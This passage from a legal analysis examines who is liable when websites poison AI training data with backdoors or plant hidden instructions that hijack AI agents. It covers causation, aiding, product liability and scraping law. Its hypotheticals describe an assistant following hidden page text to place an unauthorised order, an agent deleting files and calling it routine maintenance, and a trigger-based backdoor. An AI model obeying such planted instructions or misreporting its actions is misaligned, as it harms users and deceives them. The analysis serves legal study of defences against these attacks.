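In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's initial resistance to linking German with the task and with the name. The researchers use illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples, and q at 1, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76, close to the 72% in the experiment. The researchers treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

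The backdoor would not have produced German without both the poisoned data and the clean data, so both are but-for causes, as is the developer's decision to mix them. Similarly, in the Supreme Court's example of a sick man given poison, the poison can be a but-for cause of his death even if his illness contributed. The people who wrote the clean examples aren't liable, because they did nothing wrong, but the poisoner can't use their contribution to avoid a finding of factual cause.

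A website operator might argue that nobody could have foreseen such an odd effect. That argument is reasonable for someone who published a few strange pages without thinking about training, but weak for someone who meant to plant a backdoor, because every developer mixes web pages with other data and the operator wanted the harm that occurred.

The experiment also suggests that an expert testing suspect pages should compare a model trained on the whole dataset with one trained on the same dataset without those pages. A developer that trained a model on the pages alone might wrongly conclude that they were harmless. However, Clarke and colleagues mainly fine-tuned two small language models and didn't test initial training, the stage that uses most web pages. The effect also required clean data that closely resembled the poison. In the German experiment, general instruction data alone didn't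 produce it.

### Do the developer's choices break the chain?

Once a court accepts factual cause, it must decide whether later events make the connection too remote. In *Paroline*, the Supreme Court explained that legal cause often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable or within the risk the defendant created. If a crime victim has a car accident on the way to a therapist, for example, the criminal doesn't have to pay for the injuries from the accident.

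A superseding cause is a later act by someone else that relieves the first wrongdoer of liability. The Supreme Court applied this idea in *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), a case about an oil tanker that broke loose from its mooring. The captain got the ship to safety, but then failed to keep track of its position and ran it aground. Because his negligence was extraordinary, Exxon couldn't recover the ship's value from the companies it blamed for the breakaway.

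Scraping is unlikely to be a superseding cause. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) describes large-scale collection of public web pages as a common practice among AI companies. An operator who writes backdoor text for scrapers foresees that one will collect it and that a model will be trained on it. The operator also depends on both steps, since training is how the backdoor gets into the model.

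A developer's failure to filter out the pages is also foreseeable, particularly if the operator wrote them to look like ordinary text. A careless developer might recover less from a negligent operator, because many US states reduce compensation when the claimant was partly at fault. But ordinary carelessness by the developer rarely excuses an operator who caused the harm deliberately.

A developer that finds the backdoor's trigger but releases the model anyway, because a repair would delay the launch, resembles the captain who had reached safety. The website operator would have a good argument that the developer's decision was a superseding cause of any harm after the release. That decision would not excuse the operator's earlier damage to the model, if the law recognises it as damage. A developer that releases the model without knowing about the backdoor is doing what the operator expected.

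The number of steps between the website and the harm also matters. The university whose medical model took in the pages through a public dataset might give that model to a hospital. An operator who set out to damage any AI system could foresee some of this, but a satirist whose joke followed the same path could reasonably say the harm was a matter of chance. With a backdoor, someone must also enter the trigger. If the operator chose a phrase that people often type, its use is part of the plan, but injury to an ordinary user is harder to foresee if nobody would type the phrase by accident.

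### Hidden instructions leave a shorter trail

Most of these problems don't arise when an AI agent reads hidden instructions on a live page, as in version C. The harm may follow within a minute, and if the agent's provider keeps full logs, they will show the page's address, the text the agent received and each command the agent issued. There may be only one page that could have caused the harm.

An investigator can also easily repeat the event by giving the same agent the same request, with and without the instructions, in a test environment that contains no real files. Because agents don't always behave the same way, the investigator might run each version 100 times. If the agent deleted files in 60 runs with the instructions and none without them, that would be strong evidence that the instructions were a but-for cause of the deletion.

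If the agent read many pages, software can help find the page responsible. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a system that starts with a wrong answer and identifies the text in the model's input that led to it. Searching that input is a much smaller task than searching a training dataset. Two pages might contain the same instruction, which would bring back the problem of overlapping causes, but the investigator could test each page separately.

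The provider needs to save the text as well as the address, because the operator can later change the page or show agents something that human visitors never see. Legal cause should also be simpler to prove, since the agent is doing what the page told it to do. The operator would have the best argument if the agent asked before deleting the files and the user clicked yes. That argument might still fail if the page had also told the agent to describe the deletion as routine maintenance.

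### Joint campaigns

The three-site case would be much easier if X, Y and Z had agreed to publish pages with the same trigger. A court could then treat them as acting in concert and make each responsible for the whole backdoor, and the developer wouldn't have to prove that any one site's pages made the difference. Paroline avoided this kind of liability partly because he had no contact with most of the other offenders.

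The CFAA expressly covers conspiracy, the criminal version of this idea. Prosecutors must prove an agreement to commit the offence, but not that the pages damaged a model. In a civil case, someone must also have committed the tort.

It may be difficult to prove that people who use the same poisoning project have agreed with each other on anything. Two operators might both take text from Poison Fountain without knowing about each other. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court refused to treat people who had separately obtained fraudulent loans through the same broker as members of one conspiracy. Each operator might still have an agreement with the project itself. A private chat in which the operators chose a trigger and divided up the pages would be much better evidence of a common plan than the fact that they downloaded the same text.

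### The people who make the tools

A toolmaker who doesn't publish poisoned pages may still be liable for helping an operator who does. The leading guidance on civil aiding comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was using their services and hadn't done enough to stop it.

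The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". To be liable, the companies had to have knowingly and substantially helped with the attack itself, and general help to ISIS wasn't enough. Their services were open to almost everybody, and the family hadn't alleged that ISIS used the services to plan the attack or received special treatment.

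To decide whether a defendant is liable for helping a wrongdoer, courts consider the nature of the wrong, how much help the defendant gave and for how long, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind. Strong evidence of knowledge can make up for less help, and vice versa. A company that merely hosts a poisoned website therefore has a good defence. The makers of Nepenthes and Iocaine are in a weaker position because they have spoken openly about harming AI systems. However, their software can also protect a server, and they may never have heard of a particular operator who uses it.

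Poison Fountain is the most exposed to liability. It supplies the harmful text itself, keeps supplying it while the site is running, and encourages people to use it to damage AI. This is active help, unlike the failure to act in *Taamneh*. Freshfields' *What exactly is aiding and abetting anyway?* (2025) reports that lower courts have applied *Taamneh* differently to active misconduct and to a failure to act.

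The developer would still have to identify a wrong that the project aided. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales. One problem, according to *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025), was that Mexico hadn't identified the dealers who broke the law. A developer that can't say which websites poisoned its model would face the same objection if it sued the project that supplied them. However, the Supreme Court accepted in *Taamneh* that someone's role in an illegal enterprise can be so systematic and intentional that it aids every wrong the enterprise commits. Its example was *Halberstam v. Welch*, in which a woman who kept the books for her partner's burglary business was liable for a killing he committed during a burglary.

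The CFAA poses another obstacle because it allows private claims against "the violator" and doesn't mention people who help. A developer might have to sue helpers under state tort law instead. Prosecutors don't have this problem, because a general federal statute lets them charge anyone who aids a federal crime.

A recent copyright decision suggests how judges might decide which toolmakers are liable. In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose customers had shared music illegally (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains that a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Copyright has its own rules on liability for helping others infringe,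 so the decision doesn't control a poisoning case. By analogy, a tarpit with a real defensive use would be fairly safe unless its maker urged people to use it for sabotage. A service that supplies only poisoned training data and asks people to spread it would risk liability under either part of the rule.

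## Who is liable when a manipulated model injures someone else?

A user injured by a manipulated AI system will usually do best to sue the developer, which put the system on the market, is easy to find and can probably pay. The website operator may be far more to blame but is often anonymous. A web page is also unlikely to fall under product liability, which lets people claim for injuries from defective goods without proving carelessness.

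In a hypothetical case, Dana asks an AI assistant how much of a vitamin supplement she can safely take. The assistant searches the web and reads a page whose operator wrote it to mislead AI systems. The visible text gives a dose ten times too high, and invisible text tells AI agents to order twelve bottles from an online shop. The assistant repeats the dose to Dana and places the order with her saved card. She takes that dose and needs hospital treatment costing $40,000. She has also paid $600 for bottles she never asked for. The assistant's log shows that both the dose and the order came from this page, so nobody disputes the source of the harm.

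### Is the web page a product?

In most US states, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the physical injuries the product causes, however careful the business was. This is called strict liability. One reason for it is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. If the law treated the operator's page as a product, Dana wouldn't have to prove what the operator intended.

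American courts have mostly refused to treat text as a product subject to strict liability. In the best-known case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people went mushroom hunting with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they picked and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They said the book was misleading about the deadliest species. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that the printed book may be a product but the ideas in it aren't. It feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. The readers proposed limiting strict liability to how-to books about dangerous activities, but the judges thought nobody could draw that line clearly.

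The readers' best argument was that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. In one California case, a chart for Adirondack Airport showed a hill 1,991 feet high but left out a higher one nearby, and the owner of a lost jet sued the chart's publisher. The Ninth Circuit accepted these decisions but said a chart is like a compass, because pilots use it as a technical tool, while the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also resemble a compass.

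The false dose is clearly comparable to the mushroom book. The invisible order is harder to classify because it conveys nothing to a human reader and works only by making a machine act. Even if a court called the order a product, Dana would have two more problems. Strict liability applies to people in the business of supplying products, and the operator gave the page away. The page also did what its author intended, so it is odd to call it defective. Sabotage fits better under the torts for deliberate harm.

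European law reaches the same result for text. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

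Downloadable poisoning software looks more like a product than a web page does, because it performs a function, and strict liability can protect bystanders as well as buyers. But programs such as Nepenthes are free, and a tarpit that produces nonsense is working properly. Dana would therefore have to argue that the design itself was unreasonably dangerous to strangers, which is implausible for nonsense. The argument would be much stronger against a company that sold website owners a program for hiding commands to AI agents in their pages. Poison Fountain falls in between, because the text it supplies is computer code that somebody might run.

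*Winter* doesn't protect Dana's operator from every claim. The publisher in *Winter* had neither written nor edited the book, and the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The court noted that a claim for intentional or malicious misrepresentation might have been stronger, but the readers hadn't made one. The operator wrote the page and knew the dose was false. In many states, someone who makes a false statement expecting another person to pass it on can be liable to whoever relies on it. The operator would argue that an AI assistant isn't a person, but this seems a weak defence for someone who wrote the page for AI assistants to repeat.

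Dana could also sue the operator for negligence. Because she was physically injured, the usual bar on claims for purely financial loss would not apply. Her main difficulty may be identifying the operator.

### When is an AI assistant defective?

A claim against the developer would probably allege a design defect, a failure to warn, or both. Many states recognise two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide use this test in their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the claimant usually has to identify a safer alternative.

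Dana could suggest that the assistant check any medical dose against a standard reference before stating it. If this check cost the developer $200,000 and prevented ten injuries like hers, at $40,000 each, it would avoid $400,000 of harm, and leaving it out would be hard to justify. The developer might reply that the check would also block correct answers about unusual treatments, and a jury would have to weigh that drawback too.

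A backdoor learned in training might support a different claim, for a manufacturing defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, and the seller is strictly liable even if it took every possible precaution. A food company is in this position if somebody contaminates its ingredients and it sells the result without knowing. A poisoned model fits this category imperfectly, because every copy contains the backdoor and manufacturing defects usually affect only some items. The claim also wouldn't help Dana, because the operator's page never became part of the model.

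To prove a failure to warn, Dana would have to show that a proper warning would have prevented her injury. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes probably covers an ordinary wrong answer, but it doesn't disclose that an assistant holding her card details can follow instructions on a stranger's website. If the developer had given that specific warning and she hadn't read it, she would probably lose this claim, though she might still win on her design claim.

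### *Garcia* and the chatbot cases

Developers used to answer such claims by saying that software isn't a product. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that courts had generally not held software vendors liable under product liability law for ordinary cyberattacks. The researchers expected the wider harms from machine learning to make that position harder to maintain.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell, who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the decision as rejecting the argument that software can't be a product.

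The ruling was narrower than that title suggests. Conway accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. She held that the app was a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app, not from ideas expressed in it. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots said, but also that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave the characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that these alleged design flaws had made the harmful conversations possible.

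The developer would say that the wrong dose is information, like the mushroom book, so Dana would have to blame a feature, such as the way the assistant presents an unknown website's claim as its own advice. The unwanted order is a much clearer design problem, because the assistant failed to distinguish its user's wishes from a stranger's and could spend money without asking. But strict product liability generally covers physical injury and damage to other property, not a purely financial loss, so Dana probably couldn't use it to recover the $600. She would do better to ask for a refund, dispute the card payment, or sue under contract or consumer-protection law.

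*Garcia* also suggests how a court might treat an argument that the operator is a parts supplier. A company that supplies a defective component can be liable for injuries from the finished product. Garcia argued that Google had supplied part of Character.AI, and Conway let that claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and customised computing services. But Conway said it wouldn't have been enough for Character.AI to use similar technology that Google had made publicly available. By the same reasoning, a page that anyone can read doesn't become a component merely because a developer trains a model on it.

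Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she never decided whether the app was defective. Character.AI has since settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026), so no final judgment followed the ruling. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early victories might give claimants "false hope". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) is more confident, and describes courts as extending an approach based on a system's functions from social media to chatbots.

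Later cases haven't settled the matter. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the court wouldn't extend the state's product liability law to social media, and argues that California should. An injured user can therefore lose the product liability argument and still win a negligence claim by proving that the company was careless.

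Google argued in a May 2026 motion that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's outputs because they constantly change (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). A developer could argue the same about Dana's dose, which the assistant might not have repeated a day later. The argument is less convincing for the order, because the ability to spend money without confirmation is a stable feature of the design.

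The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). It was still unclear whether the company could be held legally responsible when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* appeared on December 1, 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), a related federal suit survived a challenge in April. The judge in that case was deciding whether the suit overlapped too much with the state cases, so the ruling does little to resolve whether ChatGPT is a product.

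The real claim most like Dana's comes from a Florida pastor. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. His complaint is about the chatbot's advice, not sabotage by a website.

A hostile website would give the developer two further defences. One is Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. But in those cases the model had usually composed the harmful words itself, whereas Dana's assistant repeated a stranger's false statement. The defence would be strongest if the assistant had quoted the page and named it, and weakest for the order, since there the assistant acted on the page instead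 of passing on its contents.

The developer might also argue that it couldn't foresee the attack. OpenAI similarly argues in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But hidden instructions are easier to foresee than one customer's crime, because developers test for them. A third party's act also rarely relieves a defendant of liability if the defendant should have guarded against it.

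The injured person may not be a user. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over false accusations that Google's Bard chatbot allegedly made about him (Claims Journal, 2026). Someone defamed by a chatbot because of a poisoned page could try the same kind of claim, which doesn't require a defective product. State governments can sue too. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

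### The new European rules

The EU has largely settled whether software is a product, which American courts are still arguing about. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software, so the release date of Dana's assistant could decide which rules apply.

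Under the directive's introductory notes, information such as the contents of e-books and media files isn't a product. The operator's page is therefore still outside product liability. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a commercial activity, which would protect the makers of most tarpits.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. An assistant that a stranger can easily take over could therefore be defective even if it works perfectly on websites without malicious content.

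The developer couldn't reduce Dana's compensation by blaming the operator. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and the introductory notes give the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. Dana would still have to show that the product was defective, because an attack alone doesn't prove it. Her own carelessness could reduce the award, for example if she had ignored a clear warning on the bottle about the dose.

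Developers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time couldn't have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict it. It would be little use in a claim over hidden instructions, because researchers have discussed them for years and the defence doesn't cover a known defect, even if nobody has managed to fix it. A developer also couldn't defend itself by showing that the operator wrote the page after the assistant's release. The weakness already existed, and the directive generally holds manufacturers responsible for software defects while they control the software's updates.

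Dana's case should be easier to prove than in the United States. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and Dana shows that it is likely. These rules could matter a great deal to someone injured by a model with a backdoor, who has no access to the training data.

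The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim, but a freelancer who lost only client files wouldn't. Dana could claim for her injury but not for the $600, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to bring, so national contract and tort law still governs the purchase.

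EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its 1989 product liability statute. In early December 2026 it was unclear how many of the 27 countries would finish on time. A delay would matter to claimants because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. Courts in a country that missed the deadline would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allowed.

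### How well must a developer guard against hostile pages?

Whether a developer was careless, or its product less safe than people are entitled to expect, depends on what precautions the law requires. The EU's AI Act comes closest to specifying them. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

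This rule may not apply to Dana's assistant. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, but usually not a general shopping and information assistant. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for most of these uses. Where Article 15 does apply, a violation could help an injured person's claim under the new product liability rules, because a court must presume a product is defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.

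The United States has no equivalent rule, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has long acted against companies with poor security. In 2003 it settled with the clothing company Guess, which had told customers that it had measures in place to protect their information. The FTC alleged that the company's website had been vulnerable to SQL injection, the database attack described earlier, since at least October 2000, and that a visitor used this attack in February 2002 to read customers' credit card numbers. The settlement required Guess to set up a security programme and have outside experts assess it, though the company admitted no wrongdoing.

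Calo and colleagues want to extend this kind of responsibility to AI systems. They argue that a company that fails to anticipate that its system could be tricked is as irresponsible as one with inadequate ordinary security, since the victim may suffer the same harm either way. If the law treated only break-ins as a security problem, companies would have too little reason to make their systems harder to fool. They suggest the FTC could avoid that by treating weak resistance to known attacks as an unfair practice, without having to decide that tricking a machine is hacking.

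Developers can't always prevent an attack they know about. Guess could have used a cheap and reliable fix, but Calo and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that no defence against specially altered inputs had worked. Siva Kumar and colleagues observed in the same year that courts had no industry standard for distinguishing careless from responsible development. More recent tests show that both training-data filters and leading AI agents still let some hostile content through. If every successful attack proved negligence, being careful would not protect developers from liability.

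Calo and colleagues' view is still persuasive if the duty is to take reasonable precautions, which needn't depend on recognising a hostile page. The developer could have made Dana's assistant ask before spending money, whatever it had read. A developer that left out such a simple safeguard would look quite like Guess, but one whose filter missed a few hundred well-disguised documents among billions would not.

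*Guess* also has limits as a precedent. It was a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. The FTC alleged that the company broke a promise about security, so a developer that advertises its agent as safe from hidden instructions would be more exposed than one that describes the risk honestly. Consumers can't sue under the statute the FTC used, so Dana would have to rely on state law, perhaps citing the settlement as evidence of what a careful company does.

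### Can the developer recover the money from the operator?

A developer that compensates Dana may be able to recover some or all of the cost through contribution or indemnity. Contribution is a claim by one wrongdoer that another should pay a fair share of the same loss. Indemnity shifts the whole loss to another party, usually because the party that paid was liable without being at fault. Both are separate from the developer's claims for harm to its own business.

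If a court finds the operator 75% responsible for Dana's $40,000 injury and the developer 25%, how much she can collect from each depends partly on whether state law lets her collect the full amount from one defendant.

| State's rule | Dana can collect from the developer | The developer can seek from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes the full amount | $40,000 | $30,000 in contribution |
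| Each defendant owes only its own share | $10,000 | Nothing |
| Full amount, and the developer qualifies for indemnity | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If each defendant owes only its own share, Dana has to find the operator to collect the other $30,000. Under an exception in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a defendant that should have protected someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm but didn't must also pay the share of the person who did the harm. A court might apply this exception to a developer that left its assistant open to hidden instructions, which would help Dana, but the exception comes from cases such as those against landlords who failed to keep out intruders.

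The developer can generally get contribution from the operator only if the operator is also liable to Dana. That should be possible to show here, because the operator deliberately lied about a dangerous dose. If the assistant had instead repeated a satirist's joke about vitamins, the developer might have to compensate Dana for a badly designed product while the satirist owed her nothing, and the developer would then bear the whole cost. A developer that refunds Dana's $600 as a goodwill gesture may also be unable to recover it from the operator.

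In many states, a defendant that settles can seek contribution from another wrongdoer only if the settlement also ends the injured person's claim against that wrongdoer. A developer that paid Dana $40,000 for a release covering only itself could therefore lose its contribution claim against the operator.

Under the new European directive, national law governs whether the developer can recover from an outsider such as the website operator. Since the page isn't a product, the developer would have to show that the operator committed a wrong under that law. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets anyone liable for damage seek a fair contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, even if one is liable for a defective product and the other for deceit.

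If only one person is injured, the developer might spend more identifying an anonymous website operator than it could recover. It would have more reason to try if the same page had hurt hundreds of users, but few operators could pay for that many injuries. The operator's insurance may not cover the claims either, because liability policies commonly exclude harm the policyholder caused on purpose.

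## Do self-protection and free speech shield the operator?

Self-protection and free speech shield operators who do little harm far better than those who do a lot. Website owners may keep scrapers out, and they can probably waste the time of one that persists, but the law limits how people may protect their property. The First Amendment, which limits how far American governments and courts can punish speech, protects jokes and mistakes written for human readers but gives much less protection to text written to make another person's computer malfunction.

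### Consent and the developer's own fault

An operator accused of planting a backdoor with the 300 pages (version B) will want to argue that the developer brought the harm on itself by scraping pages that robots.txt disallowed. Tort law has several rules for such arguments.

Someone who consents to an interference usually can't sue over it. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, consent doesn't count if the person was substantially mistaken about what would happen or how much harm to expect, and the other side knew of the mistake or caused it by deception. A developer that collects backdoor text believes it is collecting ordinary text, and the operator wrote the pages to create that belief. The consent defence is stronger in version A, because anyone who scrapes the web at scale expects to pick up nonsense.

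Assumption of risk requires the claimant to have known about the particular danger and chosen to face it. Developers know that the web contains poisoned data, but general knowledge is rarely enough. In the English case *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man entered a wood to gather nuts, knowing it contained spring guns (guns that fire when an intruder touches a wire), and one wounded him. The court refused him compensation because he had known the risk. Parliament outlawed most spring guns seven years later, but the principle still applies to lesser dangers. An operator who put a clear warning at the top of the directory could rely on this principle, but a robots.txt entry alone probably wouldn't be enough.

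Comparative fault reduces compensation instead of defeating the claim. If the developer loses $28,000 and a jury finds it 40% responsible because it ignored robots.txt and filtered badly, it could still recover $16,800 in California. Some other states would give it nothing if its share reached 50%. The defence helps least when the operator intended harm, because courts traditionally don't reduce damages for intentional harm on the ground that the victim was careless. An English statute expressly rules out that reduction for intentional trespass to goods. In a criminal trial, a victim's carelessness is no defence.

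A developer's conduct may matter more if the developer asks a judge to order the pages taken down. Judges can refuse such orders to claimants who have behaved badly in the same matter, a rule known as unclean hands. A company that disguised its crawler to get past a block could lose its request on this ground, but the rule might not apply to one that only fetched pages disallowed in robots.txt, because it is unclear whether doing so is unlawful.

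### Is scraping public pages unlawful?

The United States has no general statute on scraping. *The Great Scrape* (Solove and Hartzog, 2025) describes the law after decades of litigation as a "murky gray zone", in which scrapers and websites have each won cases under the same legal theories.

In the best-known dispute, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their workforces. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit decided that the copying probably didn't violate the CFAA. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the court distinguished computers that require authorization from public-facing websites, which don't. By that reasoning, a developer that copies the 300 public pages probably hasn't committed a computer crime. But LinkedIn later won on breach of contract, because hiQ had accepted a user agreement that prohibited scraping.

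Most small websites couldn't copy LinkedIn's success. Courts generally enforce terms that a visitor accepts by clicking a button, but they are reluctant to enforce terms that supposedly bind people just for visiting, unless the visitor had actual notice or the site made the terms conspicuous. Federal copyright law can also displace a contract claim. ZwillGen explains that in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a California federal court rejected X's claim over its users' posts because the claim would have created a private copyright system alongside the one Congress enacted.

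Another judge in the same district was more receptive to Reddit's claims against Anthropic. In March 2026 she sent the case back to state court, holding that copyright law didn't displace any of Reddit's five claims. The order describes Anthropic as "contractually bound" by Reddit's user agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). But the judge relied on Reddit's allegations and decided only which court should hear the case.

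Copyright law may make some scraping unlawful. When Ropes & Gray surveyed the law, appeals courts had not yet settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, which requires no permission. The Third Circuit has since ruled against a defunct legal research startup over content from the database Westlaw. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

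Scrapers take a greater legal risk when they get around a real barrier. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Google sued SerpApi under this section because the company disguises automated searches as ordinary users' searches to copy Google's results. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that the judge accepted fake browsers, rotating internet addresses and automated CAPTCHA-solving as circumvention.

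The judge still ruled against Google in its case against SerpApi. *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026) quotes her July ruling that the statute doesn't apply to search results without copyrighted content, and that a barrier must operate with the copyright owner's authority. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that she dismissed the remaining claims in November and gave Google 21 days to amend them.

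An operator who wrote their own website would have an advantage over Google here, because they own the copyright and can authorize the barrier themselves. But they would have to base the claim on the site's real pages, since US copyright doesn't protect nonsense that a program generated without a human author.

Other claims about barriers have survived early challenges. A Manhattan judge largely declined to dismiss Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity (Law360, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). The suit concerns Reddit posts taken from Google's search results (MediaPost, *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026). A judge in California found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections to collect training videos (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*).

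### Can robots.txt bind a scraper?

A US court has held that robots.txt isn't a barrier under the DMCA. The publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of ignoring the robots.txt files on sites such as CNET and Mashable. Judge Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He added that disregarding a request isn't circumvention.

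Ziff Davis then tried to add that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey the file automatically. Stein rejected this too, three days after his first ruling, because the file has no effect unless a crawler's maker chooses to honour it.

These rulings interpret one statute, so they don't decide whether robots.txt matters in contract or tort. Law professor Eric Goldman found only 17 cases mentioning robots.txt files in a large legal database, and concluded in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that nobody yet knows. He thought the first ruling cast a little doubt on treating the file as one of the "gates" in *Van Buren*.

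Chang and He make the best case for holding crawler companies liable. They argue that a website operator who publishes a robots.txt file offers the site's content on stated conditions, and that a company accepts the offer when its crawler reads the file and takes the content. The content's value to the company satisfies the requirement that a contract involve an exchange. If the file excludes crawlers from the whole site, there is no offer to accept, and the file works more like a "no trespassing" sign. Chang and He would also let websites sue for negligence, arguing that a reasonable crawler operator follows a convention the whole industry knows.

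The contract argument has an obvious gap, because the owner of a crawler that never reads robots.txt gets no notice of the terms. When the search company Qihoo ignored its rival Baidu's robots.txt, a Beijing court refused to call the file a contract but held that Qihoo had breached commercial ethics, partly because Qihoo used such a file itself. Many AI companies also have robots.txt files on their own websites, so an operator could make the same argument against them.

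Robots.txt has more legal force in the European Union. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved that use. For online content, owners can reserve it by machine-readable means, which Chang and He take to include robots.txt. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A US court held in *Field v. Google* that a website owner who doesn't exclude crawlers may give them an implied licence, but a Belgian court refused to treat the absence of a robots.txt file as permission for Google News.

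Atkinson wants courts to give websites a right to exclude scrapers, but he thinks robots.txt probably wouldn't be enough. A company could miss the file by accident, whereas someone who rotates internet addresses to get past a block knows they aren't welcome. He would ask whether the scraper deliberately bypassed a technical barrier in a way that an ordinary visitor wouldn't. The scraper in the 300-page example fails to obey a request but bypasses no barrier, so it wouldn't be trespassing under his test.

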